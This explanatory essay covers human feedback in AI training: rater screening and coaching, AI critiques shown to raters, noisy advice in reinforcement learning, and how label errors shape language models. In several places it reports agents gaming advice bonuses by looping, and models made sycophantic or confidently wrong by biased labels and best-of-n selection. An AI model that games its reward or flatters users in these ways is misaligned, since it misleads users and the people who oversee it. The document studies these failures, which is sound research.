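OpenAI used a test to select the roughly 40 contractors it hired for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that the researchers wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting potentially harmful text. Coyne (2026) reports in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that agreeing with the researchers less than 75 per cent of the time counted against applicants but did not automatically rule them out. The researchers also scored applicants'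 written answers to sensitive prompts.

Those who passed received an introduction to the project and detailed instructions for each task, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. When labeling training data, they were instructed to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. In the final evaluations, they were instructed to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the same person could correctly prefer one output when labeling training data and the other when evaluating the same pair.

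OpenAI used a separate group of labellers, who had not taken the screening test, to check whether the model also suited other people. These labellers agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened labellers did. The comparison provides no evidence that the test made people more consistent, though it was not an experiment on screening.

Coyne reports that in 2022 Anthropic instead let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and removed only a few whose work was very poor. Its researchers hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

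More recent projects have emphasized expertise more. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA collected from over 6,400 people. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of languages other than English had to be fluent in them. Three to five people judged each pair independently and gave a reason in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use language models. For the first HelpSteer dataset, in 2023, candidates had to complete a training course and pass preliminary assignments before joining.

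Wang and colleagues report very high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, and credit strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. For each pair, they kept the three ratings closest to one another, and they dropped the pair if even those differed too much. This filtering would raise agreement no matter who did the rating, which is a reason not to treat the figure as a measure of the raters' skill.

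Training may also affect how strongly people express a preference. In Wang and colleagues' data, the raters for general questions, science and code, managed by Scale AI, mostly called one answer "better" than the other. The multilingual raters, managed by the translation company Translated, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, but also that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the answers differed less. If the companies' habits are the reason, the scores of a reward model trained on preference strength will partly reflect which company supplied the rater.

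### Guidelines, search engines and AI critiques

The developers in these accounts combined selection, training and filtering, so the accounts don't show how much training contributed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports a more direct test of what materials raters need as they work. The same people labelled three similar sets of comparisons. For one set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For another, they also had notes a language model had written for the item, including the type of task, how objective it was, the qualities to look for and guidelines for judging. For the third, they had the notes and could also use search engines and leading language models.

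Adding the notes and guidelines raised the resulting reward model's average benchmark score by 1.1 points, and the full set of tools raised it by 3.2. Before the test, the researchers trained reward models on the three sets of items and found that their scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The 1.1-point gain is not much larger than that, so it could partly reflect the choice of items. That choice is less likely to explain the 3.2-point gain.

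It is unclear what the tools improved. People can use a search engine or a language model to check claims they would otherwise have guessed at, but they can also copy the language model's opinion. Wang and colleagues banned such tools for their raters. They also warn that GPT-4, which some earlier projects used in place of human raters, tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. If raters copy a model, the data will contain its bias but be recorded as human judgement.

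*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the help of one AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped them notice the same real faults, or it may have anchored them to its opinion. A trial with one paper and four raters is too small to show which happened, and higher agreement wouldn't settle it because both explanations predict it.

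The difference matters most when a project combines several people's votes. Suppose each of three raters is right 75 per cent of the time and they err independently. Their majority vote is right 84 per cent of the time:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

Now suppose a critique raises each rater's accuracy to 82 per cent, but all three raters follow it, so they are right and wrong together. Their majority vote is then also right 82 per cent of the time, which is slightly worse than before, even though each rater has improved and agreement has risen from 63 to 100 per cent. To avoid this, a project could ask for a first judgement before it shows the critique, or give each rater a different critique.

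*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) suggests another way to reduce the risk. Community Notes lets ordinary users write and rate short corrections to social-media posts. The paper proposes having AI tools argue against one another about a note, so that raters see possible flaws or invented evidence and do not just reward persuasive writing. The proposal belongs to scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to help people supervise systems that may be faster or more eloquent than they are. An experiment would need to test whether raters judge better with two opposing critiques than with one.

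AI can also check a rater's reasons afterwards. In the second part of the peer-review trial, an AI inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8 from the original reviewers' written comments. One reviewer had given a 3, but the AI apparently read that reviewer's comments as a 6. A project that collects a sentence of explanation with every label, as NVIDIA did, could look for similar mismatches and return those items to the rater. Checking afterwards keeps the rater's first judgement independent of the AI, although the AI can misread a comment.

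The right help also depends on the type of error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fact-checking and expert labels when people prefer fluent but wrong answers, and more specific written rules when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Telling raters to be careful about confident answers won't help much if they can't check the facts.

### Judging better or agreeing more

The main objection to training raters is that it may teach them to agree with the designers without making them better judges. In a mild example from the driving game, researchers asked people after the training how often they had agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Those trained on regret averaged 6.3, but those trained on totals averaged only 4.2, so they had often disagreed with the rule they followed.

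People can conform in this way without distorting their values. A person who thinks coins are worth 10 points can compare totals using that value, and the algorithm will then recover it. The experiment doesn't show whether this works in practice, though, because the researchers supplied the values as well as the rule. Most training for chat raters goes further and teaches people which answers to prefer.

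Whether this is a fault depends on why a developer asks people for feedback. Coyne distinguishes three purposes. Under "extension", raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. Under "evidence", raters help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. Under "authority", raters have a right to influence the system because they represent the public, as a small legislature might.

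Under extension, the aim is for raters to conform to the company's taste. If a company wants its assistant to sound calm and formal, no independent fact makes that choice right or wrong, and Coyne thinks the company has a good claim to make it. The company can reasonably select raters who share its taste, train them with worked examples and overrule them when they depart from it. The InstructGPT researchers openly worked this way, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, since they had written the instructions and answered the labellers' questions.

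If raters are trained to repeat the designers' answer to a factual question, such as whether a medication dose is correct, the designers learn nothing new from them. Teaching raters how to check a dose improves their evidence without telling them what to conclude.

Conformity does more harm when the aim is to measure what a community thinks. Suppose 40 per cent of people find a phrase offensive and the designers do not. If a screening test removes half of the people who find it offensive and nobody else, the share among the remaining raters is 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent. These raters will agree with one another more than the full group did, but the estimate will be 15 points too low.

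If raters are consulted because they have the authority to decide a question, selecting them for agreement removes the reason to listen to them. Coyne's example is whether an assistant should take a position on a politically disputed question or decline to answer. If the public has a claim to decide this, a panel that the company has picked and coached cannot decide it on the public's behalf.

Problems also arise when a project mixes these purposes without saying so. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labellers to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a labeller could take this to mean company policy, personal judgement or community standards, so some disagreement between labellers may come from the instructions. A company may also present its product as reflecting the public's judgement while controlling what the raters say, which would shift responsibility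 onto people who had no power to decide. Coyne recommends separate instructions, raters and checks for each kind of question, but leaves open how to weigh conflicting results.

Coyne's scheme seems too simple in treating tests against the designers' own labels as a clear sign of extension, because those labels may come from an outside source. If the designers took the correct dose from a medical reference, a rater who matches their label has also matched the reference. To find out what its training does, a project could train a random half of its raters, then have everyone judge two sets of items, one with answers from an outside source and one with answers that rest on the designers' opinion. If training raises scores only on the second set, it has taught raters to conform to the designers, but if it also raises scores on the first, they have learned to judge better.

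*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that people often have no settled view and construct one when asked. If so, training raters is partly defensible, because the instructions may override few existing opinions. But the labels then reflect the instructions more than the raters, and developers should not count them as evidence of what people want.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to have the same raters train and evaluate a model, because a model that has learned the raters' quirks will score well with them. People who never saw the training material are better evaluators. The model's users are one such group, and as Cai and Li point out, they are the best judges of answers to their own questions. Hired raters have to guess what the user meant. But the company cannot train users or make them pay attention.

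### Knowing that an AI will learn from the choice

Even without training or instructions, people may change their judgements once they know what the judgements are for. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports a study of this using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting an unfair offer costs money.

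In five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. These participants were more likely to reject unfair proposals, even when they would never face the AI themselves. They kept to this stricter standard in a later round, even though the researchers had told them that no AI would learn from it. Telling people that the training is over may therefore not restore their ordinary judgements.

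The researchers did not ask participants why they rejected unfair offers. They may have wanted to teach the AI to be fair, but in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool cautions that they may just have followed a natural urge to reject such offers, without thinking about the consequences. A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports this caution. Participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. Some would make those proposals themselves, so they could gain by accepting unfair offers now and teaching the AI to accept them later. People still rejected unfair offers, which suggests they relied more on intuition than calculation.

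The size of the effect may not carry over to labelling work, since raters compare two answers, which ultimatum game players don't do, and lose no money by picking the fairer one. The direction of the effect could still matter, because professional raters always know that they are training an AI.

Whether the change is an error again depends on the developer's purpose. If the developer wants to predict how people behave, the sample will be biased, because the same people would accept worse offers in ordinary life. But people who know they are teaching an AI may give more relevant answers if the developer wants to know how they think an AI should behave. The wording of the question can make the purpose clear. For example, people can be asked to describe an answer, by saying whether it is offensive, or to make a decision about the system, by saying whether it should be able to produce that answer.

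## What wrong advice does to an agent that also learns by trial and error

When people compare answers or clips, the reward model often has only their labels to learn from. Many robots and game-playing agents also receive a reward from the task itself, so they can find out through their own attempts that a teacher was wrong. Whether they do depends on how the advice enters the learning process and on whether the agent still tries actions other than the advised ones.

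### Three routes into the policy

Suppose the Mountain Car teacher mistakenly says "yes" to a push that slows the car. If the program adds the "yes" to the reward as +1 and its learning rate is 0.25, its estimate for that push ends up 0.25 too high. Each later try without a comment removes a quarter of the remaining excess, so about 0.06 is left after five such tries.

The effect of a mistaken "no" to a good push can last longer, because the agent corrects its estimate only when it tries that push again. If there are three actions and the agent acts at random one step in ten, it will try any given action other than the one it rates highest about once in 30 visits. In Mountain Car the agent loses a point at every step, so its estimates for the other actions soon fall below the wrongly punished one, and it tries that push again. In a task where the second-best action earns a steady reward,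 the agent may neglect the best one for a long time.

If the teacher instead suggests the wrong push and the agent obeys, the reward stays truthful. The car loses speed, and Q-learning correctly records that the push led somewhere worse. The mistake costs time and a chance to try the better push. Some learners also carry the damage backwards. Cruz and colleagues trained their table-wiping robots with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, a′:

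Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

If a′ is bad advice, the estimate also falls for the good action that came before it.

The agent can also treat each comment as evidence about which action is best, without changing its reward or its estimates. A mistaken comment then changes the agent's belief about which action is best, by an amount that depends on how reliable it assumes the teacher is.

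### How far the agent believes the teacher

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, introduced a method of this kind called Advise. It assumes that each comment is correct with probability C, independently of the others. If an action has received D more approvals than disapprovals in a given state, the probability that it is good is

P(good) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

For D = 2 and C = 0.8, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. It falls to about 0.69 at C = 0.6 and 0.31 at C = 0.4, where praise counts against the action because the person giving it is usually wrong.

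The agent multiplies this belief by what its own experience suggests. Suppose the teacher has twice approved the worse of two actions, and the agent's experience favours the better one by 9 to 1. With C = 0.8, the two approvals favour the worse action by 16 to 1, so the agent still takes it 16 times in 25. It will prefer the better action only when its experience favours that action by more than 16 to 1.

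The method fails badly if C is set to 0.8 but the teacher is right only 40 per cent of the time. A wrong action then gets about six approvals in every ten comments. After ten comments D is about 2, and the agent gives the wrong action a 94 per cent probability of being right, when the figure should be 31 per cent. After 50 comments D is about 10, and the odds it gives the wrong action are about a million to one in favour. With C set correctly, the same 50 comments would have put the probability below 2 per cent. Griffith and colleagues argue that enough feedback will reveal the best action whenever C differs from one half, but this holds only if the agent's value of C is on the same side of one half as the teacher's true accuracy.

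Griffith and colleagues tested wrong assumptions about a teacher's accuracy only with a simulated teacher who was right 80 per cent of the time, in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. An agent that assumed an accuracy of 0.55 made almost no use of the feedback. One that assumed 1.0 learned faster than one that assumed the true 0.8. They warn that overestimating accuracy can still produce a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. An agent that assumes 1.0 becomes certain after a single approval, so it needs further comments to undo a mistake.

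Real teachers can be right less than half the time. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the earlier Mountain Car experiment, the students who judged the car were right 48.5 per cent of the time, against 94.9 per cent for those who suggested actions. Judgements that accurate are close to random. Among 100 random judgements, a surplus of ten in either direction would not be unusual, but an agent that assumes C = 0.8 would again treat it as million-to-one odds in favour of the more frequent verdict.

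### Consistency, quantity and obedience

In their table-wiping task, Cruz and colleagues varied how often the simulated teacher gave advice, how often the advice was right (its consistency), and how often the learner followed it (its obedience). They trained 100 learners in each setting.

The teacher's consistency, meaning how often its advice was right, mattered most. When advice came on a quarter of the steps and was right 75 per cent of the time, learners did not do significantly better than without a teacher. At 80 per cent they still performed much as they did without one, and at 95 per cent they did about as well as with perfect advice. Giving advice more often made little difference, and at 75 per cent consistency it slightly lowered the reward. When teachers were inconsistent, learners that followed only a quarter of the advice did much better than learners that followed all of it.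 Learners that followed a quarter of the advice also benefited when it was perfect.

Many wrong actions in this task, such as reaching for an object with a full hand, immediately end the attempt with a reward of −1. Consider a task of 20 steps in which the learner obeys all advice. If the teacher advises on a quarter of the steps and is right 95 per cent of the time, 78 per cent of attempts contain no wrong advice. If the teacher is right only 75 per cent of the time, 28 per cent of attempts contain none, and if that teacher advises on every step, only 0.3 per cent do. In a task where single mistakes matter less, such as Mountain Car, frequent advice from an unreliable teacher should do less harm.

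The specialist in the short route earned the most reward but taught worse than the all-rounder, because its experience was uneven. It had visited each state 1,121 times on average, with a standard deviation of 1,571. The all-rounder's standard deviation was 948. Total experience was also a poor guide to teaching ability, since a specialist in the long route had the most visits but spread them even less evenly. Cruz and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the adviser with the smallest standard deviation in visits per state. They compared only two advisers in one task, so the rule is more a sensible guess than an established result.

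### A good rule that taught a bad habit

Advice that is right in nearly every situation can still do harm. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) used a version of the Atari game Kangaroo without enemies, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. The agent could learn this without help. They then gave it the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" in advance, by raising the estimated value of going up. The agent began to climb down ladders so that it could climb them again.

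A short calculation shows how a small bonus can have this effect. The researchers' method for using advice keeps the estimate for the advised action at least a margin δ above the best alternative. Suppose all positions on a ladder look the same to the agent and moving on it earns nothing. Going down is then worth γ times the value of going up again, and going up must be worth δ more than that:

Q(up) = γ Q(up) + δ

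Q(up) = δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a margin of 1 point becomes 100 points for being on a ladder. If the baby is worth less than that, the agent will estimate that staying on the ladders is worth more. If the rule had only guided the choice of action, it would have given the agent no reason to climb down. Griffith and colleagues saw similar loops when they added feedback to the reward. Their Pac-Man moved back and forth between two squares until a ghost came near.

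Advice did modest measured harm in Kangaroo. Golivand and colleagues checked the agent's behaviour against three criteria for good play, written by the language model GPT-5. The agent met all three without advice and also with the ladder rule alone, but only two when the researchers combined the ladder rule with extra rewards. In a harder version with a monkey, the agent met at most one of four criteria with either the ladder rule or extra rewards. Agents that could ask an expert about the states where they were most uncertain met three, or all four if the expert also named the features that mattered. Advice seems to help most when the agent is stuck, and to carry more risk than benefit when the agent would have learned anyway.

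### Advice that ends and advice that stays

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (Moreira, Rivas and colleagues, 2020), eleven people, mostly new to AI, each chose 100 actions for a simulated robot arm that had to sort six objects by colour and shape. The agent stored these actions and their true rewards along with 900 random ones, then learned alone for 300 episodes, so the teachers had little time to do harm. Agents without a teacher collected an average total reward of 370, those with human teachers 590, and those advised by an already trained agent 607.

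One person gave wrong advice at first, and their agent earned less reward early on, then caught up and finished with a total reward of 561. Moreira and colleagues describe this as 111 per cent more than an unaided agent, but their comparison is with a single agent that earned only 266. The gain over the unaided average is 52 per cent. Even confused advice may have been better than the random actions it replaced, because one misplaced object ends an episode and random actions rarely produce a success the agent can learn from.

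*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar recovery. The researchers wrote bad, good and better advice by hand, to imitate the range they had seen from language models, and used it to start agents off in small grid worlds. The bad advice might have an agent try the door before fetching the key. On two easy tasks, agents reached similar results within a million steps whichever version they started with.

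Wrong advice does more harm when the agent keeps it and always obeys it. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold and colleagues simulated an adviser for Mountain Car who was right 94.9 per cent of the time, the same accuracy as the students. An agent that stored each suggestion and followed it whenever it returned to the same state immediately outperformed an unaided agent. But as wrong suggestions accumulated, it could no longer build up enough speed and got stuck.

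About 5 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, so an agent that stores 250 of them holds about 13 bad ones. If the adviser gave fresh advice on each visit to a state, a mistake would usually not recur. An agent that stores advice and always follows it repeats the mistake every time it returns to that state, and never tries the action that would expose the error. A second agent, which followed stored advice 80 per cent of the time at first and less often with each episode, kept the early gain and avoided the collapse. Liu and colleagues' DoorKey agent gets advice only when it asks, so it can learn to stop asking when the answers do not help.

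### When the agent has no reward of its own

Agents that learn only from preference labels cannot recover in this way, because a wrong label changes the only reward they have. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used test for such agents, in which simulated teachers compare clips of walking robots and robot arms. Each teacher is a program with access to the true reward, and it normally picks the clip with the higher total. The researchers add one fault at a time. One teacher flips 10 per cent of its labels, and another chooses by the noisy-choice model with β = 1. A short-sighted teacher gives less weight to earlier moments, so a moment 20 steps before the end counts 12 per cent as much as the final one. A fourth teacher skips pairs in which both clips are poor, and a fifth declares a tie when the totals are close.

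The two learning methods tested did fairly well with correct labels but often poorly with flipped or noisy ones. On a four-legged robot, the teachers who skipped pairs or declared ties taught better than the one who always picked the clip with the higher total reward. Part of the harm from flipped labels may come from the Bradley–Terry formula. If the model already scores the better clip 5 points higher, a wrong label pulls on the scores e⁵, or about 148, times as hard as a correct one.

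The teacher who flips labels does so at the same rate whatever the clips show. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) instead made the errors depend on what the clips showed, and trained agents with a method that tries to filter out wrong labels. With 10 per cent of labels wrong, these errors did more harm than random ones in 83 per cent of comparisons. In one extreme case, a simulated running robot scored 309 when 40 per cent of its labels were wrong at random, but only 2 when the errors fell on the pairs that were hardest for the reward model to tell apart. For a two-legged walker, however, errors of this kind did no more harm than random ones at rates of 10 to 30 per cent.

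Errors in comparing clips that really are alike tend to do less harm. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model as the teacher in a pole-balancing task. It got 46 per cent of its comparisons wrong, mostly between similar images, but the agent still scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was made at random. The error rate alone therefore predicts little about the damage.

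### Where simulated teachers mislead

Researchers use simulated teachers because they can set the accuracy exactly and repeat the experiment hundreds of times. But the same accuracy can mean different things, because studies simulate errors differently. When the adviser in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025) makes an error, it recommends the action it ranks lowest, while Liu and colleagues' adviser recommends a random action, which is sometimes right by luck.

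Bignold and colleagues found that an agent with stored verdicts learned faster than an unaided one even though the simulated teacher was right only 48.5 per cent of the time. At half that accuracy, the agent never solved the task. The way their simulated teachers err, by having the wrong action in mind, may explain both results. If the verdicts work this way too, a teacher with 48.5 per cent accuracy says "yes" to the best of three actions 48.5 per cent of the time and to each of the others only about 26 per cent of the time, so the verdicts still favour the best action. At 24.2 per cent accuracy, they would favour the wrong actions. A person whose verdicts are themselves correct 48.5 per cent of the time would not favour the best action in this way.

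Most simulations also spread errors evenly, whereas people's errors cluster. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues note in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015) that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Suppose a teacher is right 80 per cent of the time and comments five times on a wrong action. If the errors are independent, the teacher will typically disapprove four times and approve once, and Advise will calculate about a 1.5 per cent probability that the action is right. If the teacher instead always misjudges the same fifth of the states, and the action is in one of them, all five comments will be approvals and the calculated probability will be 99.9 per cent.

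The amount of feedback also varied by state in Bignold and colleagues' Mountain Car experiment. The students responded more often in states that the car reaches once it drives well, so they gave less feedback while it still drove badly. People make more mistakes before they understand the set-up, send some verdicts late and judge an action against the agent's usual behaviour. Accuracy also varies between people, and a group's average can hide a few members who are usually wrong.

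Simulation can also understate the value of people's feedback. Cederborg and colleagues had 26 volunteers judge videos of Pac-Man and used their feedback in Advise, with C set to 0.7. On one board, learners averaged 462 points with the volunteers' feedback, 444 with a simulated expert's and 426 with none. On another, the averages were 413, 372 and 354. The volunteers approved of several winning strategies, whereas the simulated expert's feedback was based on only one and marked every departure from it as wrong, even moves that belonged to other winning strategies.

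Comparisons of human and simulated feedback in preference learning are similarly mixed. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. They did better on one task, apparently because people had been asked to favour a robot that stood upright. *MENTOR* (2024) reports that human and scripted labels differed in 10 to 20 per cent of cases but led to similar learning speeds. In a maze task in *Preference Transformer* (2023), people noticed that a robot was heading the right way, but the scripted teacher's labels did not reflect this. Some simpler methods also did better with scripted teachers than with people on easy tasks. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one method did much worse with the scripted teacher than with people. A ranking of learning methods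 based on simulated teachers may therefore not hold for human ones.

### Reading the learning curve

A project can check whether agents are recovering from bad advice by plotting their task reward alongside that of several unaided agents. If the advised agents start lower and then catch up, they have learned from experience to overcome the advice, and the harm is the reward they lost before catching up. Recovery is likely when the advice stops or fades, the agent keeps exploring, and mistakes lower the task's reward.

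If the agent leads early and then falls below the unaided curve, this suggests that it is still following stored errors. A curve that stays low from the start suggests that the advice is mostly wrong or has distorted the agent's estimates. Turning the advice off helps to separate these causes. If the agent's estimates are sound and it was only following bad advice, its score should rise almost at once. If the advice changed its estimates, recovery takes longer. Knox and colleagues' agents, for example, needed about 100 episodes to recover after their trainers stopped.

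Loops are easy to miss if the plotted reward includes the teacher's added reward, because that total can keep rising while the agent repeats the same few moves. A flat task reward and episodes that run to the time limit are signs of a loop.

An agent's performance can dip even when the advice is good. Moreira and colleagues saw this happen to an agent whose teacher had given almost perfect advice. On one of Cederborg and colleagues' boards, scores stalled because some agents discovered a food pellet that gave an immediate reward but could leave them trapped by the ghost. Comparing several runs helps distinguish such setbacks from those caused by a teacher's mistakes.

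When an agent learns only from preferences, researchers usually can't plot its true reward outside a simulation because they have no measure of it. The learned reward can rise while the agent's behaviour gets worse, so someone has to examine the behaviour itself.

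## What errors in preference labels do to language models

Much of what a chatbot writes has no task reward to check labels against, so a wrong label keeps influencing the model unless other labels outweigh it. Whether that happens depends on whether the errors are random or lean in the same direction.

### Random flips shrink the reward

Suppose people would pick answer A over answer B with probability p if nobody ever slipped, and a share η of the labels then flip by accident. A becomes the recorded winner if someone picked A and the label survived, or if someone picked B and the label flipped:

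p′ = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the same equation, written in terms of an annotator's reliability, which is 1 − η.

If people prefer response A to response B with probability p = 0.8, and a fraction η = 0.2 of their labels are flipped at random, the recorded probability of preferring A is 0.68. The Bradley–Terry model converts a probability into a difference in score, ln(p / (1 − p)), so the learned difference falls by almost half, from 1.39 to 0.75. A still scores higher, as it would at any noise rate below one half.

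Strong preferences shrink proportionally more than weak ones, because the recorded probability can never exceed 1 − η. At η = 0.2, no difference can exceed 1.39 points, however strongly people feel. A preference that 99 people in 100 share shrinks from 4.60 points to 1.35, while one that 55 in 100 share shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12. The strong preference then counts 11 times as much as the weak one, down from 23 times. Each preference keeps its direction, but the trade-offs between them change. If the strong preference is for avoiding a false statement and the weak one is for a friendlier tone, the model may now accept a false statement in exchange for enough small improvements in tone.

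This calculation simplifies by applying a single flip rate to every pair. If most flips fall on close pairs, strong preferences keep more of their weight than calculated here.

### Shared errors change the target

How far the language model moves towards the higher-scoring answer depends on how hard developers optimise it. If λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

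π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)

where π₀ is the starting model and r is the learned reward. A smaller λ means harder optimisation.

The table compares three sets of labels for a model that, before training, is equally likely to give a correct but hesitant answer and a wrong but confident one. The correct answer is worth one point more. The first set has no errors, and the second has 20 per cent of its labels flipped at random. In the third, there are no random errors, but every labeller adds 1.5 points for confidence, which puts the wrong answer half a point ahead. The last three columns give the share of wrong answers after training.

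| Labels | Learned lead of the correct answer | λ = 1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.00 | 27% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| Random flips | 0.57 | 36% | 9% | 0.3% |
| Shared bias | −0.50 | 62% | 88% | 99% |

Harder optimisation almost removes the effect of the random flips, but it turns a moderate bias into near-uniform behaviour. A small difference in bias can then decide which answer the model usually gives. If people added 0.9 points for confidence, the correct answer would still score 0.1 points higher, and with λ = 0.02 the model would give it 99 per cent of the time. If they added 1.1 points, the model would give the wrong answer just as often. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis, describes such a change as a leap from one style of answer to another rather than a gradual drift.

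Developers can also optimise by generating several answers and keeping the one that scores highest. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) prove that if higher-scoring answers are at least as likely to show a bad behaviour as lower-scoring ones, choosing from more answers never makes the behaviour rarer. For example, if half of a model's answers flatter the user and flattering answers always score higher, the best of four answers will be flattering 94 per cent of the time. If the behaviour goes with lower scores, the same selection makes it rarer.

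The proof covers any score, including one learned from human labels, but the paper's experiments used no human labels. They tested methods that train a model to agree with itself, and these methods increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) more often than they reduced it. Africa and Mani attribute most of the changes to training on the model's own outputs and less to selection, so the experiments only weakly support this mechanism.

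### What random errors cost in practice

To measure how much label errors harm a language model, researchers need to know the correct labels. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They had a much smaller language model write eight answers to each prompt, then paired the answers and labelled the pairs with a chosen share of errors, from 5 to 50 per cent. They trained the small model on these labels with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that needs no separate reward model. The small model's win rate was the share of prompts on which the reward model scored its new answer above one it wrote before this training.

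According to the abstract, ten more percentage points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, but losses of 20 to 30 points occurred only when more than 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. Below 30 per cent, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Even with 45 per cent of labels wrong, the trained model won more than half the time. Its win rate fell below half only at 50 per cent, where the labels contain no information. Later papers, including *RE-PO*, which speaks of "tens of percentage points", have repeated the abstract's warning without this context.

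The flip formula helps to explain this pattern. For close pairs, the learned difference is roughly 1 − 2η times the true one. Going from 10 to 20 per cent noise reduces that factor from 0.8 to 0.6, a loss of a quarter, while going from 40 to 50 per cent reduces it from 0.2 to zero. The noise rates that Gao and colleagues cite for real preference data are mostly 20 to 40 per cent, below the range where the curve is steepest.

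They also compared three kinds of error: flips at a fixed rate, choices that follow the noisy-choice model, and labels based on scores with random error added. All three did similar harm at the same noise rate, so the researchers concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. That conclusion is too broad, because none of the three favours a particular kind of answer, as a labeller who likes confident prose would.

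More recently, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) found similar losses in *PLC-DPO*. They used six methods designed for unreliable labels to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on data with 5 to 30 per cent of the labels flipped, and measured each result's win rate against a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. As noise rose from 5 to 30 per cent, the win rate fell by 8 to 23 points for four of the methods, or about 3 to 9 points for every ten points of noise, and changed little for the other two. Each figure comes from one run on 80 prompts and has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so only the general trend is informative.

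### Why the same noise rate can do different harm

The harm also depends on how many labels teach the same rule. If 2,000 labels all teach one rule and 30 per cent are flipped, 1,400 are still correct and the rule is easy to find. If the labels instead teach 200 unrelated rules, with ten labels each and the same error rate, the wrong labels will outnumber the right ones for about one rule in 20 and tie with them for another one in ten.

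Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, give a mathematical account of this. In their model, the examples form two clusters that call for opposite responses. If the clusters are far enough apart, a model trained for a limited number of steps will judge nearly all new examples correctly, provided that

η ≤ 1/2 − O( ((2 + c)/c) · √(log N / N) )

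N is the number of labels, c measures how tightly packed the clusters are, and O stands for a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. With enough labels, the tolerable noise rate approaches one half. The factor (2 + c)/c is 2 for tight clusters with c = 2 and 17 for loose ones with c = 1/8, so the loose clusters need roughly 70 times as many labels to tolerate the same noise.

Im and Li tested the prediction by training language models on statements that did or did not express a given attitude, with up to half the labels flipped. The attitudes were a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make "acausal trades", which are deals with parties one cannot communicate with. In the internal representations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two clusters of statements were 5.1 units apart for the first attitude and 18.3 for the second. Accuracy stayed high at higher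 noise rates for the second attitude than for the first. A smaller Llama model, whose clusters were closer together, was the least robust to noise on both attitudes, and a version of the larger model tuned to follow instructions was the most robust.

The same set of labels can therefore be good enough for one model and too noisy for another. The tests were easier than ordinary chat training, though, because the model only had to favour one of two fixed responses. Writing a good answer draws on many preferences at once, which is closer to the case of 200 rules with ten labels each.

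### Training on corrected answers

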